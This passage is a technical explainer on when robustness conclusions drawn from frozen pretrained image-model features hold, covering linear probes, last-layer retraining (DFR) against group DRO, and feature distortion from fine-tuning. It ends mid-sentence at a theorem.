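# Robustness conclusions drawn from precomputed features of frozen pretrained image models: when they are valid

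## How a robustness experiment on frozen features works

Frozen features are the outputs of a large pretrained image model whose weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, stay fixed while a researcher trains a smaller model on those outputs. In pretraining, which is the expensive stage, a company or laboratory trains a neural network on millions or billions of pictures and then releases its weights. Given a new picture, the network produces a feature vector, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, and pictures with similar content tend to get similar vectors. A simple classifier that takes only these vectors as input can often tell bird species apart with good accuracy.

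The same shortcut has become a common way to study robustness, meaning how well a system keeps working when pictures differ from those it was trained on. It is appealing because it takes little compute. However, the part being studied is tiny, and nearly all the processing happens inside a network that the experiment never changes, so it is often unclear how widely the conclusions apply.

### The pipeline

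The large network, called the backbone and written g, turns an image x into a feature vector g(x). The small classifier, called the head and written h, turns that vector into a prediction h(g(x)). *Frozen Feature Augmentation for Few-Shot Image Classification* (Bär, Houlsby and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into three steps: picking a pretrained model and one of its layers, running a dataset through it and storing the outputs, and training a light model on the stored outputs. A robustness experiment adds an easily overlooked preprocessing step near the beginning and a test on shifted data at the end.

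Most experiments store the output of the last layer before the original classifier. Its length depends on the architecture. In *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues, 2026), it ranges from 512 numbers for ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, to 2,048 for ResNet-50, and is 768 for ViT-B/16, a mid-sized vision transformer that splits the image into 16-by-16-pixel patches and relates them to one another. An earlier layer is sometimes a better choice. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found that final-layer features do well on data close to the pretraining data, while earlier layers become more useful as the data move away from it.

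Preprocessing fits each image to the backbone's input format. A common recipe, which *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) applies to its test images, resizes the image to 256 pixels and crops it to the central 224 by 224. On a square image, the crop removes about 23% of the area, so cues near the edge never reach the backbone.

The backbone then runs once over every image in inference mode, so that the same pixels always give the same vector. The stored vectors form a feature cache. *CanViT* (2026) describes completing this step before head training begins, after which the training loop reads only the stored vectors. Caching loses nothing when the inputs are fixed. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, 2026) studies how to estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation from pictures. Dolgov trained a head with the backbone running every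 time, then applied it to the cache, and the errors matched to within 0.0005. This equivalence no longer holds when training alters the pixels at random, because each altered image needs its own pass through the backbone.

The usual head is linear. For each class k it has a weight vector w_k and an offset b_k, it scores the class as w_k · g(x) + b_k, and it predicts the class with the highest score. Training on n stored vectors with correct labels y_i looks for the weights W and offsets b that minimise

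(1/n) Σ ℓ(W g(x_i) + b, y_i) + (τ/2)‖W‖²

where ℓ is a loss that grows as the scores favour wrong classes, and τ sets how strongly the fit discourages large weights. With the standard logistic loss this problem is convex, so there are no poor local solutions to get stuck in. Only W and b move. For ten classes and 768 features they come to 7,690 numbers, against about 86 million in the ViT-B/16 backbone. Some heads are much bigger: the object detector in *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces a widely used family of backbones, has 100 million parameters of its own on top of a frozen network of 7 billion.

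Finally, the researcher tests the system on in-distribution data, which come from the same source as the task's training data, and on out-of-distribution data, which come from a different source. The researcher then compares the two scores.

### What it costs

Take 50,000 training images and the 768 features of ViT-B/16. At four bytes per number, each image needs 3,072 bytes and the whole cache about 154 MB. The same images as uncompressed colour pixels, 224 by 224, would fill about 7.5 GB. The cache fits in the memory of any laptop, and a head trains on it in minutes. (Storing one vector per patch, as Bär and colleagues do for heads that combine the patches themselves, multiplies the size by 196 at this resolution, to roughly 30 GB.)

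Dolgov gives measured times for 28,000 images. Training a head on cached features took about two and a half minutes on an ordinary CPU. Training a head for 20 passes over the data, rerunning the frozen backbone on each pass, took about 1.8 hours on a free cloud GPU, and training the last stage of the backbone as well took 2.0 to 2.3 hours. The hardware differs, so the ratio is only rough, but most of the time saved seems to come from storing the backbone's outputs rather than from freezing its weights.

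The gap widens with larger backbones. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) reports that each full training run of a large DINOv3 model took 18 to 19 hours for two passes over the ImageNet photographs, and that its fifteen runs took about 280 GPU-hours. Bär and colleagues used cached features and could try 100 combinations of training settings for each experiment, with run times on the order of minutes. With the compute needed for three full training runs, a group can instead train hundreds of heads, which lets it report error bars and tune every competing method properly. One backbone pass can also serve several tasks, which *DINOv3* emphasizes as a practical advantage.

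### Four kinds of robustness

Natural distribution shift means the test images come from a different real source than the training images, such as another hospital, country or decade. *Drift Happens* (2026) tests nine pretrained backbones with linear heads on yearbook portraits, where the shift is the passage of time. ImageNet is the standard collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet classifiers are usually tested on a re-collected test set (ImageNet-V2), sketches (ImageNet-Sketch), paintings and other renditions (ImageNet-R), and photographs that earlier models got wrong (ImageNet-A).

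A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. In the Waterbirds benchmark, the cue is the background. Its training set has 4,795 images: 3,486 landbirds on land, 1,069 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026, *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*). A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on this set but get every image in the two small groups wrong. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy of any group.

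Common corruptions are noise, blur, fog, heavy compression and similar damage, applied without targeting the model's weaknesses and usually at several severities. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are the corrupted versions of two standard test sets. Doing well on corrupted images does not guarantee doing well under natural shift. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) compared linear heads on DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, with linear heads on Proteus, a model trained to imitate DINOv2 using far fewer images. At the ViT-B size, Proteus had lower error on ImageNet-C (38.6 against 42.8) but also lower accuracy on ImageNet-A (52.4% against 55.5%).

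An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker computes for a particular image to make the system fail. The attacker looks for a change δ to the pixels that makes the loss of h(g(x + δ)) as large as possible, while changing each pixel value by at most a small limit ε. An experiment can pass shifted, regrouped or corrupted test images through the backbone and cache their features in advance, but it cannot do this for adversarial images because they depend on the finished head. Some experiments alter the stored vector instead, but this feature-space perturbation is a different test from an image-space one.

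### Probes, fine-tuning and two meanings of "frozen"

A linear probe is a linear head trained on frozen features. Fine-tuning trains the head on the task data along with some or all of the backbone's pretrained weights. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) describes probing as the simplest way to reuse a model and the one that needs the fewest computing resources, but notes that the backbone cannot adapt its internal representation to a new domain. In the survey's comparison, the probe had the lowest validation AUC of all the strategies, at 59.5%, where guessing gives 50%.

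A backbone is called "frozen" if its weights stay fixed while the head is trained. The term is used for two quite different experiments, depending on how the backbone was trained beforehand.

In one kind of experiment, the backbone stays exactly as released. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026), for example, uses a linear head on Waterbirds features from CLIP, a model that learned by matching pictures to captions. In the other kind, the backbone is trained on the task itself and then frozen. Holstege and colleagues also use Waterbirds and refer to linear probes, but they first fine-tune a ResNet-50 on the Waterbirds training images for 50 passes and then extract the features. In *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) also train every backbone on the task's training images before freezing it.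 Last-layer retraining, which discards a trained model's head and fits a new one, normally belongs in this second group.

Whether the backbone was fine-tuned on the task affects how a result can be interpreted. Fine-tuning for 50 epochs on images in which water predicts waterbirds may have made the background more prominent in the backbone's features. A backbone straight from pretraining has not had this training, though its pretraining data may have contained the test images or others much like them. Fine-tuning also takes more compute, since the backbone must be trained on the task before any features can be cached. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* compares probes of the same ViT-B before and after fine-tuning, which is still the clearest way to see what the task training did.

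### Four kinds of claim

Researchers draw four kinds of conclusion from these experiments, and each has its own standard of validity.

A claim about the head is a claim that, on given features, one way of fitting the head is more robust than another. It is valid if the competing heads use the same vectors, are tuned equally carefully, and differ in their results by more than chance variation between runs. It applies only to the backbones in the experiment. For example, *FairRSFM* (2026), a benchmark of models for satellite imagery, compares bias-reducing methods within each frozen backbone and treats differences between backbones as only descriptive, because the backbones have different heads.

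A claim about the information in the features concerns whether the vectors contain what a robust classifier would need. A low score may not mean the information is missing. Shi and colleagues joined each photograph of a car or a plane to a handwritten digit that matched the photograph's class perfectly in training but was random in the test. With heads fitted on the training data, backbones trained without labels and a backbone trained with them all identified the photograph about 51% of the time, close to chance. With heads refitted on data where digit and photograph were unrelated, the seven label-free backbones scored between 78% and 88%, while the supervised one scored only 51.5%. The label-free features had contained the information, but the original heads had not used it.

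This is also a reason to be careful with the argument in *Stranger Things* (2026) that any gap which survives a linear probe is encoded in the backbone. Its probe on DINOv3 scored 23.9 points lower on objects in unusual surroundings, but changing only the head's training images cut the gap to 6.0 points, so missing information cannot explain most of it. High scores can also mislead people about what a network has learned. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows in a simulation that a linear readout recovers two hidden variables almost perfectly from a random, untrained network once that network is about 100 units wide. A valid claim about the information in features therefore needs a head whose training data let it learn to use that information, and a comparison with features from an untrained network.

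A claim that the whole system, h(g(x)), will keep working in deployment needs a test that starts from pixels and includes the cameras, disturbances and, where relevant, attackers the system will face. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* warns that good probe results on well-curated benchmarks may overstate robustness in real clinics.

The broadest of the four claims is that a training method, such as a loss, sampling scheme or augmentation, makes image models in general more robust. It is valid only if the benefit also appears with other backbones and datasets, and when the backbone's weights are trained too.

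Suppose a team trains a classifier to sort photographs of mushrooms into edible and poisonous. In the training set, most edible mushrooms stand on grass and most poisonous ones on dead leaves. The team caches features from one frozen backbone and fits two heads, one with the ordinary loss and one with a loss that gives extra weight to the rare combinations of mushroom type and background. Over ten random subsamples of the training data, the second head raises worst-group accuracy from 61% to 78%, with an improvement in every subsample.

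That is good evidence about the head, because only the loss changed while the images and vectors stayed the same. It also shows that these features contain enough information to classify 78% of the hardest group correctly. It is little evidence about photos a forager takes with a phone at dusk, since nobody tested such photos. Nor does it support the claim that reweighting makes image classifiers robust. With a frozen backbone, reweighting could only move a boundary between fixed points. If the backbone were trained too, the points would also move, and a network with 86 million adjustable parameters might fit every training photograph, rare or common, which would leave reweighting almost nothing to correct. The gain might disappear or grow, and an experiment on cached features cannot show which.

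## The view that the last layer decides robustness

A classifier that fails on unusual images may still have features good enough to classify them correctly. Its last layer may put too much weight on a cue, such as the background, that worked in training. If so, training a new last layer on the same features should fix most of these errors, and researchers who compare last layers on stored features are studying the part of the system that matters. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argued this in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using a method they called Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR).

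### The two benchmarks

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans or lakes, and the land backgrounds show forests. In the training set 95% of each kind of bird has the matching background, which is why only 184 landbirds appear on water and 56 waterbirds on land. (Kirichenko and colleagues put the two large groups at 3,498 and 1,057 images, each 12 away from the count of Holstege and colleagues.)

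In the validation and test sets, unlike in the training set, half the birds of each kind have a land background and half have a water background, so the background doesn't predict the label. Sagawa and colleagues balanced these sets to get stable estimates for the rare groups, and warned that in a typical application the validation set would be as skewed as the training set. The warning matters for DFR, which fits its head on validation images.

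The CelebA training set contains 162,770 real photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the spurious cue is gender. Only 1,387 of the photographs, less than 1%, show blond men.

### How Deep Feature Reweighting works

DFR starts with ordinary training on all the training images, without group labels. For Waterbirds and CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50. They then discarded its head, ran held-out images through the backbone and stored the feature vectors, rescaling each feature to zero mean and unit variance.

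DFR next balances the groups by keeping every stored vector from the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others. On Waterbirds this leaves about 500 images. A logistic regression fitted to the balanced set becomes the new head. It differs from the usual linear probe in its penalty, τ‖W‖₁, which is τ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This penalty drives many weights to exactly zero, which helps when there are 2,048 features and only about 500 images. The researchers repeated the draw and the fit ten times and averaged the weights to get a single linear head. They chose τ, the only setting to tune, by fitting on half of the validation set and scoring on the other half.

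These details affect the result. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 92.9% to 87.7%. On CelebA, a single fit gave about 85%, and the average of three fits gave 88.6%.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, and its accuracy in the worst group was 73.8%. When they tested it on the same birds against plain grey, accuracy was 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The same change raised accuracy from 38.4% to 94% for a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background. They also found that a network's score for a whole image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If the two contributions simply add up, a linear head can reduce the background's contribution and leave the bird's unchanged, which would help explain why a new head could be enough.

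### Results beside group DRO

The natural rival is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues developed for large networks. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so 56 waterbirds on land barely count. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here θ is all the parameters of the network f_θ, including both backbone and head, and n_g is the number of training images in group g. The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group. For each training image, it multiplies the weight of that image's group by exp(ηℓ), where η is a step size and ℓ is the image's loss, then rescales the group weights so they sum to one. It then takes a gradient step on θ to reduce the image's loss, scaled by q_g. A group with high losses therefore gains influence over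 the updates until its losses fall.

Group DRO also needs strong regularization to help large networks, because they can fit every training image. The loss is then close to zero in every group, which leaves group DRO nothing to correct. With standard settings, it scored 41.1% in the worst CelebA group, the same as ordinary training. Making the penalty on large weights a thousand times stronger than usual raised this to 86.7%. The best published figures, 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, came from a search over penalties, stopping times and a correction that favours small groups.

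Kirichenko and colleagues compare DFR with these figures and with Just Train Twice, which trains one network to find the hard images and then trains a second with extra weight on them. The percentages are worst-group accuracies.

| Method | Group labels used to fit the model | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Just Train Twice | None | 86.7% | 81.1% |
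| Group DRO | Training set | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| DFR | Validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% |

A few minutes of logistic regression thus matched a method that has to train the whole network, usually many times. DFR also worked when the original classifier was very poor. A new head raised one badly tuned Waterbirds network's worst-group accuracy from 24.1% to 88.0%. However, DFR lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. Some loss is expected because these averages weight the groups as in the training data, where the spurious cue helps.

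### Ordinary and robust training after the same retraining

The two methods may reach similar scores for different reasons. Group DRO changes every weight in the network, so its advantage over ordinary training could come from better features. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks with group DRO and with ordinary training, discarded the heads and fitted new ones with DFR.

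On Waterbirds, group DRO scored 90.6% and ordinary training 68.8% before retraining the last layer. Afterwards, group DRO scored 90.0% and ordinary training 91.1%. No robust training method kept an advantage of more than one or two points on any of the four image datasets and two text datasets tested. The best group DRO networks apparently had a nearly optimal last layer already, since DFR did not improve them except on a satellite dataset whose validation and test images are more recent than its training images.

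The extra regularisation that group DRO needs seems to act on the last layer too. Many group DRO networks had low worst-group accuracy late in training, and retraining the last layer largely restored it. On CelebA, ordinary training without any weight penalty gave the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the penalty settings, about five points below the best, but the highest after the last layer was retrained.

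This comparison justifies experiments that vary only the head. If the same procedure recovers equally good classifiers from the features produced by robust and ordinary training, the difference between the original classifiers must have come mostly from their heads. A researcher who freezes the features and compares ways of fitting the head would then be varying the part responsible for most of that difference.

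These results justify less than they may seem to. They concern spurious correlations, and most come from backbones fine-tuned on the task, although a head on plain ImageNet features already scores 88.7% on Waterbirds. They also concern the choice of training method, not the choice of backbone, which matters a great deal. With ConvNeXt Large, a bigger convolutional network pretrained on a larger ImageNet collection, Izmailov and colleagues reached 97.2% on Waterbirds after retraining. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from random weights, DFR got only 53.9%, probably because 4,795 images are too few to learn the bird features that any head would need.

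### The price in group labels

The comparison between DFR and its rivals slightly favors DFR. Nearly all these methods need validation images with group labels, because researchers choose settings by worst-group accuracy on those images. Just Train Twice and group DRO use them only for this, while DFR also uses them to fit the head. This is a real advantage on Waterbirds, where a balanced set of about 500 validation images contains about 125 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set.

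Kirichenko and colleagues reply that anyone who has such labels should use them to build a better model, not only for tuning. This is sensible advice for practitioners, but following it in a comparison of methods mixes the effect of retraining with the effect of extra data from the rarest groups.

They also ran two versions that use the same data and labels as group DRO. One fits the new head on a balanced subset of the training images. It reached 90.2% on Waterbirds but only 80.7% on CelebA, well short of group DRO. They suggest this is because the backbone has already been fitted to those images, so their features differ from those of new images from the same group.

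The other version keeps the minority groups out of backbone training and uses them only to train the head. It scored 89.9% on Waterbirds and 89.0% on CelebA, against 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. This seems to be better evidence for the view than the 92.9% in the table, because the backbone was fine-tuned without any images of waterbirds on land or blond men, and a linear head still came within 1.5 points of the best robust training.

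A more recent comparison is less favourable to DFR. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) added DFR's balanced images to the training data of the rival methods and measured accuracy on the minority groups. Group DRO then beat DFR on four of six datasets, including Waterbirds (76.7% against 73.3%), though some of its leads were within the variation between runs. DFR won on CelebA and on UrbanCars (87.1% against 82.2%). The networks started from random weights, so their features were probably weaker than those in most published experiments. Still, the comparison suggests that some of DFR's original lead came from the extra labelled images.

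### Why retraining the last layer works

A 2023 paper by Tyler LaBonte and others reported that, surprisingly, a new head helped even when the held-out images were a random part of the training data, with the same imbalance. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues looked for the reason in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), but their initial hypothesis turned out to be wrong.

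The hypothesis relied on neural collapse, the tendency of features from training images in the same class to cluster around the class average late in training. Majority images dominate that average, so the original head would learn a biased boundary. The features of held-out images do not collapse in this way. A new head fitted to them might therefore move towards the boundary with the widest margin, which in some settings is also the most robust.

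The experiments did not support either part of this view. The ratio of feature spread within each class to the distance between classes did not approach zero, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The new heads were also still far from the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps. In any case, a group's smallest margin predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations below 0.3 on Waterbirds.

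Group balance explained the results much better. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1, separately for the network's training data and the held-out set, while keeping the amount of data constant. A new head brought clear gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training data. A head fitted at a given ratio scored about as well as a whole network trained at that ratio. Across ratios, the correlation between the two scores was at least 0.9 on Waterbirds, but it fell to 0.35 in one setting on CelebA.

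The earlier "free" gains had a similar source. On Waterbirds, the held-out images came from the validation set, which is more balanced than the training set. On CelebA, the original network was trained with a class-balancing method that works badly on that dataset, which left the new head a lot to correct.

Retraining the last layer removes bias about as well as training the whole network on equally balanced data. It is an easier way to get the same result, using labels for only a small set of images. A comparison between two heads therefore means little if one was trained on better-balanced data. Balance seems to account for most of what DFR achieves, though Holstege and colleagues also get gains from whitening the features.

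Hill and colleagues point out that there is no good theory of why ordinary training learns the useful features alongside the spurious ones, and that nobody has worked out exactly how the new head shifts weight from the spurious features to the useful ones.

### Backgrounds, textures and corruptions

Waterbirds has an artificial cue and only two classes. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried DFR on ImageNet models, where the results were more mixed.

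To test the effect of backgrounds, they used ImageNet images sorted into nine broad classes, some edited to place each object on a random background. A head fitted to the original images correctly classified 86% of the random-background images and 92% of images with the object on plain black. They then fitted a new head on random-background images and changed the backgrounds of the test images in seven ways. Predictions stayed the same in 92.4% of cases, up from 87.5%. The share of random-background images that the system assigned to the background's class fell from 14.8% to 11.2%, so about three-quarters of those errors remained.

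The texture experiment shows the limits more clearly because it includes backbones trained in full on the same data. Standard ImageNet models tend to classify by texture, whereas people mostly use shape. Researchers measure this with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. A model's shape bias is the share of its decisions that follow the shape. Stylised ImageNet contains the training photographs repainted in the style of paintings, which removes most of the useful texture. The last three columns of the table give accuracy, and the ImageNet-C figure is an average over 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths.

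| Backbone trained on | Head trained on | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| ImageNet | Stylised | 34.0% | 65.1% | 24.6% | 36.7% |
| ImageNet | Both | 30.6% | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |
| Stylised | Stylised | 81.4% | 60.3% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| Both | Both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |

Training a new last layer on stylised images alone raised shape bias by 12.6 points, while training the whole model on them raised it by 60. Most of the larger increase therefore required training more than the last layer, and Kirichenko and colleagues say that the highest shape bias still requires training the whole model.

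With both kinds of image, how much of the benefit of full training a new head captures depends on the test. On the artworks in ImageNet-R, the new head gained 3.4 points and full training 3.8. On ImageNet-C, the gains were 0.9 and 5.9 points. A plausible reason is that noise and blur disrupt the early stages of the network, so the information is lost before the features reach the head. A new head helped a vision transformer somewhat more, raising its ImageNet-C score from 49.7% to 52.0%.

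Shape bias is a poor guide to robustness. The head trained on stylised images raised shape bias but lowered accuracy on corrupted images. A ResNet-50 trained on both collections and then fine-tuned on ImageNet had lower shape bias (20.5%) and higher ImageNet-C accuracy (42.3%). Kirichenko and colleagues take this result as a sign that the last layer largely determines shape bias. If they are right, shape bias is weak evidence about the underlying features.

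### Skin lesions and chest X-rays

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to classifying photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. Nearly half of the benign photographs show a coloured patch on the patient's skin, and no malignant photograph does, so a patch reliably indicates a benign lesion in training. To create the missing group of malignant lesions with patches, the researchers pasted patches into some malignant validation and test images.

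| Group | Ordinary training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but they track the group that was worst before retraining. Under the usual definition, the worst group after DFR is benign lesions without a patch, at 77.7%, so worst-group accuracy rose by about 13 points, not 21. After DFR, the model detected many more cancers but also raised many more false alarms. A clinic might well accept that tradeoff, but part of the gain may come from a general shift toward classifying lesions as malignant.

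Even after retraining, accuracy was also higher with a patch than without one, by 18 points among benign lesions and 13 points among malignant ones. These gaps are hard to interpret because pasted patches may look different from real ones, which would help a classifier tell the two patch groups apart.

Le and colleagues then looked at individual features. DFR had set 96% of the weights to zero, and some of the features it dropped responded mainly to patches or image edges. Some of those it kept responded only to the lesion. Others focused on the lesion when there was no patch and switched to the patch when there was one. A linear head can only change how much such a feature counts, and cannot separate its response to the lesion from its response to the patch. The researchers caution that their result may not extend to other datasets and that the maps they used to locate each feature's focus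 may be inaccurate.

Izmailov and colleagues found their clearest exception with chest X-rays, where DFR rarely improved the networks. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the spurious cue was a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The researchers suggest that the original heads may already have weighted the features correctly. The features may also have contained little more information for a better head to use.

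### Missing and mixed features

Retraining also fails when the backbone never learned the relevant feature. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half, and trained small networks on them from random weights. When the digit matched the vehicle in 99% of the training images, a new head could classify the vehicles almost as well as a network trained without the digits. When it matched in every image, a new head did no better than the 61.4% it reached on a network trained only on digits. Shi and colleagues' supervised backbone failed in much the same way. Retraining still works for Waterbirds networks trained without any birds on the wrong background, presumably because those networks had already learned bird features from ImageNet.

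Chew and Wang found a subtler problem in convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer produces a grid of values for each feature, one per image region, and the network averages each grid into a single number. The same feature may respond to the vehicle in one region and to the digit in another. The grid keeps these responses separate, but a new head receives only the average, which mixes them.

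To measure the effect, they replaced either the vehicle or the digit with one from another image and recorded how much the prediction changed. The vehicle accounted for 69.9% of the total change in an ordinary network, 81.6% after DFR and 95.6% in a network trained without the spurious correlation. They then replaced the plain average with a small attention module, which learns how much each region should count, and trained it together with the head on the balanced images. This raised the vehicle's share to 95.2%. Retraining the last convolutional layer along with the head gave a share of only 85.7%, even though it adjusted many more weights than training the attention module and head, so extra capacity does not explain the difference.

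The effect on accuracy was smaller. The attention module beat DFR on all six datasets, by 1.2 to 4.0 points. It still works with a frozen backbone, but the cache has to hold the whole grid, which is 49 times as many numbers per image for a ResNet-50 at the usual resolution. The module helps only when the cue and the object occupy different parts of the picture. On handwritten digits whose colour was the spurious cue, it did about as well as DFR.

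## The view that freezing preserves robustness that fine-tuning loses

Retraining only the last layer makes sense if the backbone's features are already good enough. A stronger reason to leave the backbone alone would be that further training damages it. Fine-tuning usually gives higher in-distribution accuracy than a linear probe, and researchers who tested on shifted data mostly fine-tuned the whole network too. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared fine-tuning with linear probing on ten distribution shifts. Fine-tuning was more accurate on in-distribution data but less accurate on shifted data. If that holds in general, freezing the backbone both saves compute and produces a more robust system than fine-tuning does.

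### Ten distribution shifts

The ten tests use six training sets. The percentages are out-of-distribution accuracies.

| Training data | Test data | Fine-tuning | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a close re-collection | 92.3% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL, the same classes from another source | 82.4% | 85.1% |
| Entity-30, 30 broad classes | Other subtypes of those classes | 60.7% | 63.2% |
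| Living-17, 17 kinds of animal | Other subtypes, such as brown bears instead of black bears | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% |
| Satellite images of North America (FMoW) | Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 71.5% | 69.7% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | 52.4% | 70.6% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5% | 46.4% |
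| ImageNet | ImageNet-A | 27.8% | 45.7% |
| Average | | 59.3% | 66.2% |

In-distribution, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% and linear probing 82.9%.

Kumar and colleagues used a CLIP ViT-B/16 for ImageNet and a ResNet-50 for everything else. The ResNet-50s for CIFAR-10, Entity-30 and Living-17 were pretrained with MoCo-v2 on unlabelled ImageNet photographs, the one for DomainNet came from CLIP, and the one for the satellite images was pretrained on unlabelled satellite images. The probe was a logistic regression. For fine-tuning, they started from a random head and used in-distribution validation accuracy to choose the learning rate and when to stop.

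Linear probing's leads on three of the ten tests (DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A) add up to 60 of the net 69 points. On the other seven, it leads by only about 1.2 points on average. All three large leads come from CLIP backbones tested on kinds of images that were probably in CLIP's web training data, so they may partly reflect the pretraining data. On DomainNet, fine-tuning also scored lower in-distribution, at 84.5% against 89.4% for linear probing. That looks less like a tradeoff than like fine-tuning that went badly, perhaps because there were only about 20,000 training images.

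The comparison holds up against some obvious objections. On ImageNet, only the fine-tuned models were trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, but fine-tuning without these changes did worse on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution test data. When Kumar and colleagues chose the settings using the out-of-distribution data, linear probing still led overall, 67.1% to 61.3%. Only on the satellite data did the lead switch to fine-tuning, 40.2% to 37.1%.

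### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar and colleagues explain the result with a network simple enough to analyse exactly:

f(x) = v · Bx

The matrix B stands in for the backbone and turns an input with d numbers into k features. The vector v is the head. Fine-tuning adjusts both to reduce the squared error on the training examples, L = Σ (v · Bx_i − y_i)². The gradient with respect to the backbone is

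∂L/∂B = 2 Σ (v · Bx_i − y_i) v x_iᵀ

Every term in this sum ends in a training input x_i. If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input, then x_iᵀu = 0 for every i. The gradient multiplied by u is therefore zero, so gradient descent never changes Bu. Fine-tuning changes the features only along directions that occur in the training data. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. It does harm because the head adapts to the changed features, and the model then applies the same head to unchanged ones.

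They illustrate this with a two-dimensional drawing, which can be turned into a numerical example. Suppose the backbone computes a single feature, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, so B = (0.6, 0.8), and the correct output is always 4/3 of that feature. The pretrained feature is then perfect, and only the multiplier v remains to be learned. All the training data lie on the first axis, where one example is enough: the input (1, 0), with correct output 0.8.

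Linear probing keeps B fixed and solves 0.6v = 0.8, so v = 4/3. At the test point (0, 3), the feature is 2.4 and the prediction is 3.2, which is correct.

Fine-tuning starts from v = 0 and updates v and B together. The two entries of B are b₁ and b₂, and the error on the training example is r = vb₁ − 0.8. With very small steps, v changes at the rate −2rb₁ and b₁ at the rate −2rv, while b₂ stays at 0.8. So v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −0.36. Training stops when vb₁ = 0.8, and the two conditions together give b₁ = 1 and v = 0.8.

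| | Head v | Backbone B | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 1.33 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Linear probing | 1.33 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.8 | (1, 0.8) | 0.8 | 1.92 |

Fine-tuning fits the training example perfectly, but its prediction off the axis is 40% too low. The head, v, needed to reach 1.33 but stopped at 0.8, because b₁ also grew and helped fit the training example. Stopping earlier would not help. The prediction at (0, 3) is 2.4v, and v climbs steadily from 0 to 0.8, so the prediction never exceeds 1.92.

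The example depends on the pretrained feature being right. Suppose the correct rule were 0.8x₁ + 0.64x₂ instead. The training example would be the same, so both methods would reach the same solutions as before. But the correct output at (0, 3) would be 1.92, so fine-tuning would be right and the probe would be far too high.

### What the theorem assumes

The general result needs good features too. Kumar and colleagues assume that a perfect linear feature extractor B* exists for both the training and the test distribution, with a best head v*, and that the pretrained B is within a distance ε of B*. They also assume a large shift: the training inputs leave some directions empty, and the out-of-distribution inputs vary in every direction. The head starts from random values or zero. At every moment of fine-tuning, the out-of-distribution error then satisfies

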